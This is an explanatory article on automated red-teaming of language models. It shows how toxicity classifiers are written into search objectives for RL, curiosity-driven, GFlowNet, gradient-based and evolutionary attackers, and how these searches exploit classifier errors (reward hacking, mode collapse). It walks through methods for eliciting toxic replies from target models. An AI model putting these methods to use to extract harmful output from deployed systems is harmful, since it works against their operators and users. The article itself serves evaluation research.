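# Toxicity classifiers as objectives for red-teaming searches, and how searches exploit the classifier

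## Toxicity classifiers and the searches that use them

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores a text, usually from 0 to 1, for how likely people are to judge it toxic, hateful or offensive. Publishers first used such classifiers to sort reader comments, and developers of language models later applied them to machine-written text. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), an engineering manager at the Google unit Jigsaw said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Jigsaw's classifier, Perspective API, to evaluate what their models wrote.

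Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. For a language model, this mostly means finding prompts that make it produce harmful text. People can do this by hand, but slowly. In automated red-teaming, an attacker (a model or an algorithm) repeatedly proposes prompts, the target (the language model under test) replies, and a classifier scores each reply. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) tested a chatbot this way. In most versions, the scores then guide the attacker's next prompts.

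Suppose a researcher counts a reply as a hit if the classifier scores it above 0.5. The attacker asks, "What do you think of your neighbour's cooking?" and the target replies, "It's awful, and he's an idiot for serving it to guests." The classifier scores this reply 0.86. A later prompt asks about a kettle, and the target replies, "This damn kettle is a stupid piece of junk." This reply insults nobody, but it scores 0.81 and also counts as a hit, because no part of the search checks whether a reply insults anyone. If questions about kettles produce high-scoring replies more reliably than questions about neighbours, an attacker that learns from the score will ask about kettles more often.

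The target may be a finished chatbot or a base language model, which is trained only to continue text and not to refuse or behave safely. A base model tends to continue in the style of its input, so it can produce toxic text without an attacker. Researchers usually measure this with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 web sentences, each split into an opening and a continuation. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard protocol, in which the model writes 25 continuations of each opening and Perspective API scores them without the opening. The researcher records the highest score and whether any of the 25 passed 0.5. A classifier can only estimate the target's base rate, which is the share of its outputs that are in fact harmful before any search begins.

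### How a toxicity classifier is made

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Jigsaw trained its toxicity classifier. Engineers first trained a model on unlabelled text, drawn equally from a multilingual web corpus and a private collection of about 4.6 billion messages and comments. The model learned to restore stretches of text that the engineers had blanked out, which taught it how people write online but nothing about toxicity. The engineers then trained it on 38 million labelled records derived from comments that clients had sent to the live service. Jigsaw had these comments translated into several languages, and human annotators labelled them for toxicity. Training on the labels adjusted the model until its output, a number between 0 and 1, was close to the annotators' judgements.

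The meaning of a toxicity score depends on how the annotators understood toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of research that has relied on the service, reports that annotators could apply the label for rudeness alone or for the likely effect alone, although the public definition requires both.

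The training arithmetic explains why people read the score as a share of raters. Lees and colleagues used a cross-entropy loss. Write *y* = 1 if a rater calls a comment toxic and *y* = 0 if not, and let *s* be the model's score. The loss for that rating is

−[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)].

If a share *p* of raters would call the comment toxic, the average loss is lowest when *s* = *p*. A model that fits individual ratings well therefore estimates that share. With majority-vote labels, it would instead estimate the chance that a majority would call the comment toxic. According to Jigsaw's documentation, as a user quoted it in a GitHub discussion, a score of 0.8 likewise indicates that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic.

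Hartmann and colleagues dispute even that. Jigsaw normalised its scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real stream of comments, and in their view the resulting scores correspond neither to agreement among annotators nor to severity. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to treat 0.8 as an exact quantity, but it matters less for red teaming, because on both accounts the score reflects how a text would strike raters, not how much damage it could do. Nearly all raters may flag a comment that swears at a kettle, but not dangerous advice that is politely worded. Raters also often disagree. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that 85% of the comments in its survey drew some form of disagreement among participants.

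The user still has to choose a threshold. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, describe websites that publish comments below a certain score without human review and others that only sort the moderators' queue by score. Researchers who evaluate language models with Perspective API commonly use 0.5, while a reply in the GitHub discussion, which concerned a different classifier, suggested 0.7 as a starting point. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 can considerably reduce the number of hits a search counts, even if the target stays the same. Hartmann and colleagues found that papers often don't report the threshold.

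### The classifiers that recur

Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 as a free web service, is the oldest of the five classifiers that recur in this work. It covers 18 languages. It scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues note is missing from the published documentation. It also scores each text without the prompt or the conversation, which is a handicap with chatbots because a reply like "Yes, all of them" is innocent by itself but can be vile as an answer. Perez and colleagues trained their own classifier after observing poor accuracy from ones that ignored the dialogue history.

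Detoxify is the open alternative to Perspective API that researchers use most. Its developers trained it on comments from three public Kaggle contests run by Jigsaw, which also develops Perspective API, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Like Perspective API, it scores a single text. Its documentation warns that profanity raises the score regardless of the author's tone or intent. Because the two classifiers share this background, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated classifiers.

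The hate-speech classifier from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) has a narrower target. The paper defines hate as abuse aimed at a group characteristic such as religion, gender or ethnic origin, which excludes other personal insults. The researchers first trained RoBERTa, a general pretrained text model, on 11 existing datasets with 468,928 entries. Twenty trained annotators then wrote texts meant to make the model err, the researchers retrained it on those texts, and the annotators tried again, producing 41,255 entries over four rounds. From the second round on, half of the new entries were copies of others changed just enough to flip the label, for instance by replacing a minority group with "the local council". Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate suite of test sentences, rose from 60% with the first-round model to 95% with the fourth. Unlike most of the others,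 this classifier was trained on texts people wrote to fool it, but those texts were short posts, and it scores single texts without a prompt.

The ToxiGen classifier is trained on machine-written sentences. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign. They wanted to keep a classifier from relying on swear words or the mere mention of a group, and 98.2% of the statements contain no slur or profanity. Each statement takes its label from the example sentences used to prompt GPT-3, toxic or benign, rather than from human raters. Annotators checked a subset and labelled 94.5% of its toxic examples as hate speech. The classifier's input is again a single statement without context.

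Llama Guard is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label a prompt and its reply as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes a version of Meta's Llama2-7b trained on a small labelled dataset organised by a list of safety risks. Users can rewrite that list in the instructions without retraining the model. Llama Guard measures something different from Perspective API, since a reply can be polite but unsafe, or rude but safe. Hartmann and colleagues consider the flexibility a mixed gain, because the definition of harm now depends on whoever writes the instructions.

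### Perspective API's updates and its closure

Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and says Jigsaw will not directly help users migrate. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service. Of these, 61 used it to grade language models, a category that includes red teaming.

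The closure makes an existing problem permanent. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without version numbers or a changelog, and announced updates only in an online group, which Jigsaw said could not cover all of them. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring the same texts in RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores dated from before September 2020. The number of sentence openings that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper's text gives 49% and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure. RealToxicityPrompts was built with 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of the score range, but after rescoring the top quarter held only 5,228.

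HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, compared 37 language models partly by the fraction of their outputs that Perspective API scored as toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues later rescored the stored outputs, which changed the toxicity values of 13 models and the ranks of 24. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved from 35th place to 23rd on the same outputs.

A red-teaming search depends on the classifier more than a benchmark does, because the scores also shape which prompts the attacker tries. An attacker trained against the 2021 version of Perspective API was optimized for a scoring function that no longer exists, and some of the texts it found may have scored high because of quirks that Jigsaw has since removed. From January, nobody will be able to rerun such a search or rescore its results. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so old benchmarks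 can still be studied, but the archive can't be used to score new replies. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise models with public weights and clear versions.

They also describe a circular setup in which some developers used Perspective API both to filter a model's training text and to grade the model. Grading done this way cannot reveal the classifier's errors, because the same errors shaped the training data.

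### High scores and harmful text

Whether a reply gets a high score and whether it is harmful are separate questions, which leaves four possible cases.

| | The text is harmful | The text is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **High score** | A real find: the neighbour is "an idiot" | A false positive: the "damn kettle" |
| **Low score** | A miss (false negative): a courteous sentence saying that people of some faith make bad parents | A correct pass: a recipe for soup |

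The search reports the top row as one list of hits. Separating the harmful hits from the harmless ones requires a held-out judge, meaning a person, classifier or language model that rates the outputs but played no part in the search. A hit that this judge rates as harmful is a confirmed hit. The bottom row also matters for safety, because a search never reports the harm that its classifier misses, but the concern here is harmless text with a high score.

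Harmless text can make up much of what a toxicity classifier flags, even without a search. If 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful (a base rate of 2%), a classifier that flags 16 of them and 5% of the 980 harmless replies returns 65 hits, of which 49 are false positives. A search can increase the proportion of false positives by steering towards the kinds of harmless text the classifier gets wrong. This is called classifier exploitation, because the score rises when the search finds false positives instead of harmful text. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, it is usually called reward hacking.

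Hartvigsen and colleagues produced false positives of this kind deliberately. Alongside ordinary generation, they used a method called ALICE, in which GPT-3 builds a sentence piece by piece and each candidate continuation is ranked by its probability under GPT-3 and a toxicity classifier's output, weighted equally. To get false positives, they started from harmless example sentences and favoured continuations that the classifier rated toxic. The benign statements that existing classifiers wrongly rated toxic included one that child abuse, racism and sexism are wrong. To get false negatives, they started from toxic examples and favoured continuations that the classifier rated harmless. Some of the resulting sentences were in fact benign, so their low toxicity scores were correct, and human readers had to separate them from the toxic sentences that the classifier had missed.

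## Writing a classifier's score into a search objective

An automated search needs a rule for preferring one prompt to another. That rule is the objective, a formula whose value the attacker tries to make as large as possible, and most searches that train an attacker use a version of the same one. Write *x* for a prompt, *y* for the target's reply and *R*(*y*) for the reply's score. With π standing for the attacker and π₀ for the language model it started from, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, give the objective as

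maximise E[*R*(*y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

E[*R*(*y*)] is the average score of the target's replies to the attacker's prompts. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the attacker's prompts drift away from those of the starting model. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the logarithm of the ratio of a prompt's probability under the attacker to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the prompts the attacker writes. If the attacker writes some question 100 times as often as the starting model would, the logarithm for that question is log 100, about 4.6. The weight β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty keeps the prompts close to ordinary language, because a pretrained language model rarely writes gibberish.

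The objective has an exact solution, which makes the effect of β easy to see. The best possible attacker is the distribution *q*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*, where *r*(*x*) is the average score of the replies to prompt *x* and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting *q* turns the objective into β log *Z* − β · KL(π ‖ *q*). This is largest when π = *q*, because *Z* does not depend on the attacker and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero when the two distributions are equal.

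Suppose the starting model generates questions about neighbours and kettles equally often, and the replies score on average 0.7 for neighbours and 0.8 for kettles. With β = 0.1, the best attacker generates *e*¹, or about 2.7, times as many questions about kettles as about neighbours. With β = 0.02, the ratio is *e*⁵, or about 148. When β is low, a small difference in score is enough to make the attacker generate questions almost only about the higher-scoring topic, whether or not the difference has anything to do with harm.

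A search can instead aim for a fixed sentence. The researcher picks the harmful output beforehand, and the search maximises the probability that the target model generates exactly that text. This requires no classifier, but it finds only what the researcher thought to look for.

### Four attackers and one chatbot

Most later work is modeled on the experiment by Perez and colleagues. Their target was Gopher, a DeepMind base language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A hand-written introduction before each conversation made it behave as a chatbot. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different introduction.

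Because classifiers such as Perspective API ignored the dialogue history, the researchers made their own by fine-tuning a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a collection of conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. They counted a reply as offensive if it scored 0.5 or more. The classifier agreed with the dataset's labels 84.5% of the time, but that accuracy can't be assumed to hold in the search, because people trying to cause offence produce a very different mix of text from a chatbot answering small talk.

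The classifier had also learned to associate a turn's position with offensiveness. In its dataset the human always spoke first, so the odd-numbered turns were human, and these were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as the even-numbered ones. When the researchers used the classifier to rate the attacker's opening questions, it flagged 3.5 times as many of them as of the chatbot's replies. They then added "Hello" as a turn before each question, which moved the question to an even-numbered turn without changing its wording, and the number of flagged questions dropped by the same factor.

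They then compared four ways of producing questions.

In the zero-shot version, the attacker continued a numbered list headed "List of questions to ask someone", and the researchers kept half a million different questions. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the target's replies as offensive, or 3.7%. The attacker didn't use the classifier's score to write the questions, so 3.7% is a classifier-based estimate of the target's base rate of offensive replies to this kind of small talk.

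The few-shot version put five of those questions into the list as examples to imitate. The researchers drew each example with probability proportional to exp(score/0.1), where score is the score of the reply to that question. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one whose reply scored 0.1.

The supervised version fine-tunes the attacker on the zero-shot questions that led to offensive replies. It makes one pass over the data, to keep the questions varied.

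The last version used reinforcement learning to train the supervised attacker further. The attacker wrote a question, received a reward computed from the score of the reply, and became more likely to write questions that earned high rewards. They tried three values of α, the weight on the KL penalty. The reward-seeking part of the training had weight 1 − α, so lowering α made the score count for more.

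| Source of the questions | Replies flagged as offensive | Questions flagged as offensive | Self-BLEU (higher means more alike) | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
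| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| People (Bot-Adversarial Dialogue) | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Self-BLEU measures how much each question's wording overlaps with the others'. With α at 0.4, the attacker roughly matched the human adversaries in hit rate and variety while asking far fewer offensive questions. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the hit rate but made the questions much more alike.

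The hit rates in the table all come from the classifier that supplied the reward. Perez and colleagues recognised the risk in this and wrote that if a classifier produces many false positives, researchers should use it only to pick out candidates for other classifiers or people to check.

### What the reward pays for

Perez and colleagues did not use the score itself as the reward. If the classifier scored a reply *s*, the attacker received

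−log(1 − *s*).

A score of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69, a score of 0.9 gives 2.30 and a score of 0.99 gives 4.61. Raising the score from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much reward as raising it from 0 to 0.9, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds the same amount again. The reward rises most steeply when the classifier is nearly certain, because a small increase in the score increases the reward by 1/(1 − *s*) times as much, which is 2 times at a score of 0.5 and 100 times at 0.99.

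Using −ln(1 − score) as the reward, instead of the score itself, can reverse the order in which a search ranks two prompts. Suppose half the replies to prompt A score 0.99 and the other half score 0.01, while every reply to prompt B scores 0.8. B has the higher average score (0.8 against 0.5), but A has the higher average reward (2.31 against 1.61). An attacker trained to maximize average reward will therefore favor A, even though only half the replies to A count as hits at the usual threshold of 0.5, compared with all the replies to B.

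If the score is read as the share of raters who would object to a reply, one rater in ten would not object at 0.9, and one in a hundred would not object at 0.99. The extra reward therefore goes to replies that are more obviously offensive, so the attacker tends to earn more for a blunt insult than for a careful argument for mistreating some group.

A further rule gave −3 to any question without a question mark, which is lower than the score any reply could earn, because −log(1 − *s*) is never negative. The rule is a crude check on form, but it doesn't depend on the classifier.

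### Mode collapse

At α = 0.3, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible". Most were variants of "If you were invisible, what would you do?", and the chatbot often replied that it would spy on people or get away with something. Researchers call this repetition of nearly identical prompts mode collapse.

The objective itself encourages the attacker to repeat successful questions. The average score rises when the attacker asks successful questions more often, even if it finds no new ones. Training makes a successful question more likely, so the attacker asks it more often and it is reinforced further. The KL penalty is the only part of the objective that counteracts this, and it does so indirectly, by pulling the attacker back towards the starting model. Hong and colleagues tested several values of the penalty's weight, β, and found that a heavier penalty made the prompts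 more varied but less successful, and that no value they tried made them both varied and successful.

A smaller replication collapsed similarly. In *No Offense Taken*, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) used GPT-2 Large, an openly available model with about 770 million parameters, to attack the chatbot BlenderBot. They kept the logarithmic reward but multiplied it by three. The classifier flagged 68.91% of the replies to their most successful attacker, compared with 1.67% of the replies to zero-shot questions, and 83% of that attacker's questions contained the same sexual word.

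The habit began before reinforcement learning. The researchers had already noticed the word in the few-shot questions they first used to fine-tune the attacker. A second attacker, which they fine-tuned on zero-shot questions before reinforcement learning, kept its questions far more varied but drew offensive replies only 4.15% of the time. A search's results can depend heavily on which successes it happens to find early.

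Mode collapse also makes the hit rate a misleading measure of how many faults a search has found. Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, reproduced the reinforcement-learning attack against a smaller target and counted each successful prompt only once. They obtained 22 successes from 200 sampled prompts and 24 from 400, because nearly all the additional prompts were redundant.

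Collapse and classifier exploitation are separate faults, and a search can have either one without the other. A search has collapsed when its prompts are too alike, and it is exploiting the classifier when the replies that score highly are harmless. An attacker that repeats one question because it reliably makes the target insult people has collapsed, but the replies it finds are harmful. If an attacker instead asks about kettles, printers and bus timetables, and the classifier gives high scores to a different harmless complaint each time, the search is exploiting the classifier even though its prompts are varied.

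The "invisible" questions are harder to judge. In one flagged exchange, the chatbot chose invisibility as a superpower because it would help it spy on other people. Perez and colleagues counted such replies as morally questionable desires, which is fair, though some readers would see only a stock answer to a party question. The 78% figure shows that the attacker collapsed, but someone has to read the replies to find out whether it was also exploiting the classifier.

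### Paying for new prompts

Hong and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by changing the objective. To the average score and the KL penalty they added two kinds of bonus:

maximise E[*R*(*y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ₀ log π(*x*) + λ₁*B*₁(*x*) + λ₂*B*₂(*x*)].

The term −λ₀ log π(*x*) is an entropy bonus. It is large when the attacker writes a prompt that it had a low probability of writing, so the attacker gains by spreading its probability over many prompts. The bonus alone does not ensure that the attacker discovers new prompts, because it can also earn the bonus by picking at random among 50 old questions.

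The other two terms reward novelty by comparing each new prompt with every prompt the attacker has written so far in training. *B*₁ falls as the new prompt shares more word sequences with earlier ones. For *B*₂, which compares meanings, a separate model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. *B*₂ falls as the new list gets closer to the old ones. Asking what someone would do "if nobody could see you" would avoid much of the overlap in wording with the "invisible" questions, but the similar meaning would still lower *B*₂. Each repetition earns less reward than the one before, so a question that worked well at the start of training gradually stops being worth asking.

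Hong and colleagues tested the new objective with a small attacker, a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and used the hate-speech classifier by Vidgen and colleagues for the score. In one task, the attacker added a few words to a truncated film review so that the target, another GPT-2, would continue it toxically. The new objective produced about as many toxic continuations as ordinary reinforcement learning, but its prompts were much more varied. With two targets trained to follow instructions, it produced toxic replies more often, and its prompts were again more varied. Hong and colleagues suspect that exploration helped here because effective prompts were harder to find.

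Simpler remedies were less effective. Making the attacker's word choice more random increased variety, but not by as much, even at a high setting. Rewarding variety in the target's replies instead of the prompts, a method from Casper and colleagues (2023), also didn't help much, because old prompts can keep producing varied replies.

These results call for some care because the same classifier supplied the reward and counted the toxic replies. The novelty terms push the attacker to try more varied prompts, but they depend only on the prompt, so a new prompt earns the same bonus whether it draws real abuse or a false positive. Hong and colleagues' examples include polite replies with high scores. Such an attacker could be good at finding many different classifier errors.

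### Sampling in proportion to reward

In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained the attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a model that learns to produce each item with a probability proportional to its reward. If one prompt has a reward of 2 and another a reward of 1, the attacker should write the first twice as often as the second. An attacker that maximised the reward would write only the first.

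Their reward for a prompt multiplies two quantities:

reward(*x*) = exp(E[log *s*]/β) · π₀(*x*)^(1/γ).

The first depends on *s*, the classifier's score for the prompt and reply together, averaged over several replies. The second is the probability of the prompt under the starting model, which favours natural language. The constants β and γ set how sharply each of them separates good prompts from bad. During training, the attacker writes a prompt and the loss is

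(log *Z* + log π(*x*) − log reward(*x*))²,

where training also learns *Z*, the constant that converts rewards into probabilities. The loss is zero when the attacker writes the prompt exactly as often as its reward warrants. If the attacker writes it too rarely, training raises its probability, and if too often, training lowers it. A question that has taken over therefore becomes less likely, which is the reverse of what happens in mode collapse.

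If γ = 1, the GFlowNet's target distribution is π₀(*x*) · exp(E[log *s*]/β), up to a constant. This has the same form as *q*, the best attacker under the ordinary KL-penalized objective, with the logarithm of the score as the reward. In theory, then, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty shouldn't collapse onto one prompt either, unless β is very small. In practice, the usual algorithms learn only from prompts the attacker currently generates, so a prompt that it stops generating early may never be sampled again. Lee and colleagues' training can return to such prompts because it replays earlier ones from memory and sometimes samples with extra randomness.

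Using log *s* instead of −log(1 − *s*) also changes which prompts the search favours. An average of logarithms drops sharply when some scores are low but barely rises when a score goes from 0.9 to 0.99, so the search favours prompts that work every time. In the earlier example, prompt A's replies score 0.99 or 0.01 with equal chance, and prompt B's replies always score 0.8. The reward used by Perez and colleagues put A ahead. With log *s*, β = 0.1 and a starting model that finds the two prompts equally likely, the attacker should write B about a billion times as often as A.

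The two constants are hard to set. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with three grammatical requests for help with wrongdoing, all of which drew replies that the classifier was almost certain were toxic. The starting model gave the requests log-probabilities of about −83, −88 and −26. With γ = 1, the gap of 57 between the first and last means that the attacker should write the last request more than 10²⁴ times as often as the first. Length probably accounts for much of the gap, since each added word multiplies a request's probability by a number below 1, and the last request was by far the shortest. Lowering β would give the toxicity score more weight relative to the log-probability, but Lee and colleagues expect that the attacker would then drift towards the classifier's errors.

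They worked around the problem with a second stage. They collected the prompts from training that passed a threshold on both quantities, then fine-tuned the original language model to imitate them, giving a prompt that barely passed the same weight as one with a huge reward. This stage took less than 5% of the total training time.

### Following the score's gradient

All the attackers so far learn from the score alone, so they have to find out by trial which changes to the prompt would raise it. Wichers and colleagues instead used the internal weights of both the target and the classifier to calculate a gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each number in the input changed slightly.

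Text can't change gradually, because a prompt consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) and there is no token halfway between "kettle" and "neighbour". Wichers and colleagues therefore represented the prompt as a table that gives, for each of six positions, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The Gumbel softmax technique draws from this table at random but returns a blend of tokens, usually dominated by one, that varies smoothly with the probabilities.

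The search then goes through these steps:

1. Draw a blended prompt from the table and feed it to the target.
2. Let the target write four tokens of reply, each of them again a blend.
3. Feed the prompt and the reply to the classifier, which returns the probability that the reply is safe.
4. Work backwards through the classifier and the target to find how each probability in the table affected that result.
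5. Adjust the table so that the reply looks less safe, leave both models unchanged, and repeat.

At the end, the most probable tokens in each position together form the prompt. Each run took three to five minutes on specialised hardware and produced one prompt, so the researchers ran the search 200 times from different random starts. In one variant, they replaced the table with a language model trained to write the prompts. In another, they added a term for fluent wording.

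The classifier in step 3 reads the prompt as well as the reply, because it needs both to recognise, for instance, that the target has agreed with something racist. The search can exploit this. Sometimes it wrote an offensive prompt, the target answered harmlessly, and the classifier called the answer unsafe because of the prompt. Wichers and colleagues tried replacing the prompt with the word "Hi" before running the classifier. The rating then depended on the reply alone, but the classifier lost the context that was the reason for training a dialogue classifier.

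### Searching token by token

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, also used gradients, but kept to real tokens throughout. Their algorithm, ARCA, searches for the prompt *x* and the output *o* at the same time. It maximises

φ(*x*, *o*) + λ log *p*(*o* | *x*),

where φ measures whatever the researcher is looking for and *p*(*o* | *x*) is the probability that the target writes *o* after *x*. ARCA starts with random tokens in both. It takes one position, holds all the others fixed, puts in the token that raises the total most, and moves to the next position. It stops when φ is high enough and the target really does produce *o* from *x*. Because the algorithm can change the output directly, it can settle on a toxic phrase and then look for a prompt that leads there, without having to stumble on a prompt that already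 works.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so trying every token in every position would be too slow. ARCA first ranks them all with a quick estimate. A single pass through the target gives some of the required probabilities exactly, and for the rest ARCA averages gradients taken at several randomly chosen tokens. It then computes the true value only for the few top-ranked tokens.

To find harmless prompts with toxic outputs, Jones and colleagues set

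φ(*x*, *o*) = Σ log(1 − *t*(*xᵢ*)) + Σ log *t*(*oⱼ*),

where *t* is the toxicity score that Detoxify gives to a single token on its own. The first sum runs over the prompt and rewards innocent tokens, the second over the output and rewards toxic ones. They chose this crude measure deliberately. When they put a neural toxicity classifier into the objective, the search returned text that fooled the classifier and was not what they were looking for.

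A search can't exploit single-token scores that way, because an unusual combination of words can't raise the total. But the "damn kettle" still counts as toxic because it contains a toxic token, and the search can't find hateful sentences made of ordinary words. Jones and colleagues counted a success when every token of the prompt scored below 0.01 and at least one token of the output scored above 0.5. By that test, ARCA reliably found examples in GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, while AutoPrompt, an earlier token search, found none. The comparison shows that ARCA is the better optimiser, but it is little evidence of how many of the outputs people would find harmful.

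For comparison, they also ran ARCA with fixed outputs, searching for prompts that led to each of 992 toxic online comments. Each comment was one to three tokens long, and at least half of the human annotators had labeled it toxic. Because the labels came from humans, the search had no classifier to exploit, but it also couldn't discover toxic outputs that weren't on the list.

### Evolving prompts

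Evolutionary search starts with a prompt, makes several altered copies, sends them to the target and scores the replies. The copy whose reply scores highest becomes the parent of the next generation. This score is called the copy's fitness. The search doesn't use gradients or require training an attacker. EvoTox, a testing framework published in 2025, uses the score from an online toxicity classifier as the fitness.

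A question about a neighbour's cooking might lead to one about the worst meal the neighbour ever served, then to one about what sort of person would serve it. If a copy mentions a kettle and the reply happens to score higher, the next copies are made from that prompt. Basic evolutionary search has no KL penalty, so how natural the prompts remain depends on how the copies are made. Rewriting whole sentences with a language model will mostly keep them readable, whereas swapping words at random will not.

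The method suits a researcher who can reach both the target and the classifier only over the internet. Its drawback is the number of queries it needs. Every copy requires a reply from the target and a score from the classifier, and online services cap requests, as Perez and colleagues note of Perspective API. A trained attacker, by contrast, can keep writing new prompts after training without querying the classifier.

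### Access and pressure on the score

The searches differ in the information they need about the two models and in how strongly they optimize the score. The ratings of optimization pressure below are judgements based on how each algorithm uses the score, because the experiments used different targets and classifiers and their results can't be compared directly.

| Search | Needs from the target | Needs from the classifier | Use of the score | Pressure on the score |
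|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot questions | Replies | Scores | Counts hits afterwards | None |
| Few-shot and supervised | Replies | Scores | Selects examples to imitate | Mild |
| Reinforcement learning | Replies | Scores | Maximises −log(1 − *s*), less a KL penalty | Strong, and stronger as the penalty weakens |
| Curiosity-driven | Replies | Scores | Maximises *s* plus novelty, less a KL penalty | Strong, but spread over many prompts |
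| GFlowNet | Replies | Scores | Matches each prompt's frequency to its reward | Depends on β; little gain above 0.9 |
| Gradient-based | Weights | Weights | Follows the slope of the score | Very strong |
| ARCA | Weights | A score for each token, computed once | Maximises the sum of token scores | Very strong on single tokens, none on whole sentences |
| EvoTox | Replies | Online scores | Keeps the best-scoring copies | Strong, within the limit on queries |

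Outsiders can't pass gradients through a chatbot offered only as a paid service or through Perspective API, though they can through Detoxify, whose weights are public. But prompts found on an open model sometimes work on other models. Jones and colleagues gave GPT-3, whose weights are not public, 100 three-token prompts that had made GPT-2 write toxic comments. GPT-3 produced toxic text for 20 of them.

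Wichers and colleagues come closest to directly comparing how much pressure different searches put on a classifier. They ran gradient search and reinforcement learning against the same target, then rescored the replies with a larger, independent classifier that neither search had used. With reinforcement learning, 10% of the prompts succeeded by the training classifier's scores and 11% by the independent classifier's. With the basic gradient search, the rates were 71% and 33%, and the independent classifier's rate fell to 12% when it scored the replies without the prompts.

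## Why maximising the score selects the classifier's errors

As the target model becomes safer, a larger share of the replies a classifier flags are harmless, even without a search. Suppose the target writes 10,000 replies, and the classifier flags 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones.

| Base rate | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Share of hits that are harmful |
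|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 180 of 9,000 | 83% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | 200 of 9,990 | 4% |

The classifier's error rates are the same in all three rows. The number of harmful replies falls from 1,000 to 10, but there are always at least 9,000 harmless ones, and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of them, or close to 200. A flag multiplies the odds that a reply is harmful by 90/2, or 45, so half the hits are harmful when the odds before the flag are 1 to 45. That is a base rate of about 2.2%, and below it most hits are errors.

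Even a target that never wrote anything harmful would have a hit rate of 2%, because the classifier flags that share of harmless replies. The zero-shot questions of Perez and colleagues drew flagged replies 3.7% of the time. If their classifier had the error rates above, the target's true rate of harmful replies would be about 1.9%, and slightly more than half of the flagged replies would be harmless.

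Real error rates depend heavily on the text. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services on four labelled datasets, each half toxic. The table gives the error rates it found for Perspective API. The last two columns are calculated from those rates as before.

| Collection | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | Harmful share of hits if half the texts are harmful | Harmful share of hits if 1% are harmful |
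|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (long reader comments) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 96% | 19% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written statements) | 1.2% | 75.4% | 95% | 17% |
| SBIC (implied stereotypes) | 21.8% | 55.0% | 67% | 2% |
| HateXplain (short posts) | 42.3% | 20.6% | 65% | 2% |

A balanced test set understates how often a classifier's flags are wrong when toxic text is rare. On reader comments, which Perspective API was built for, nearly every flag is correct when half the comments are toxic, but only about one in five is correct when 1% are toxic.

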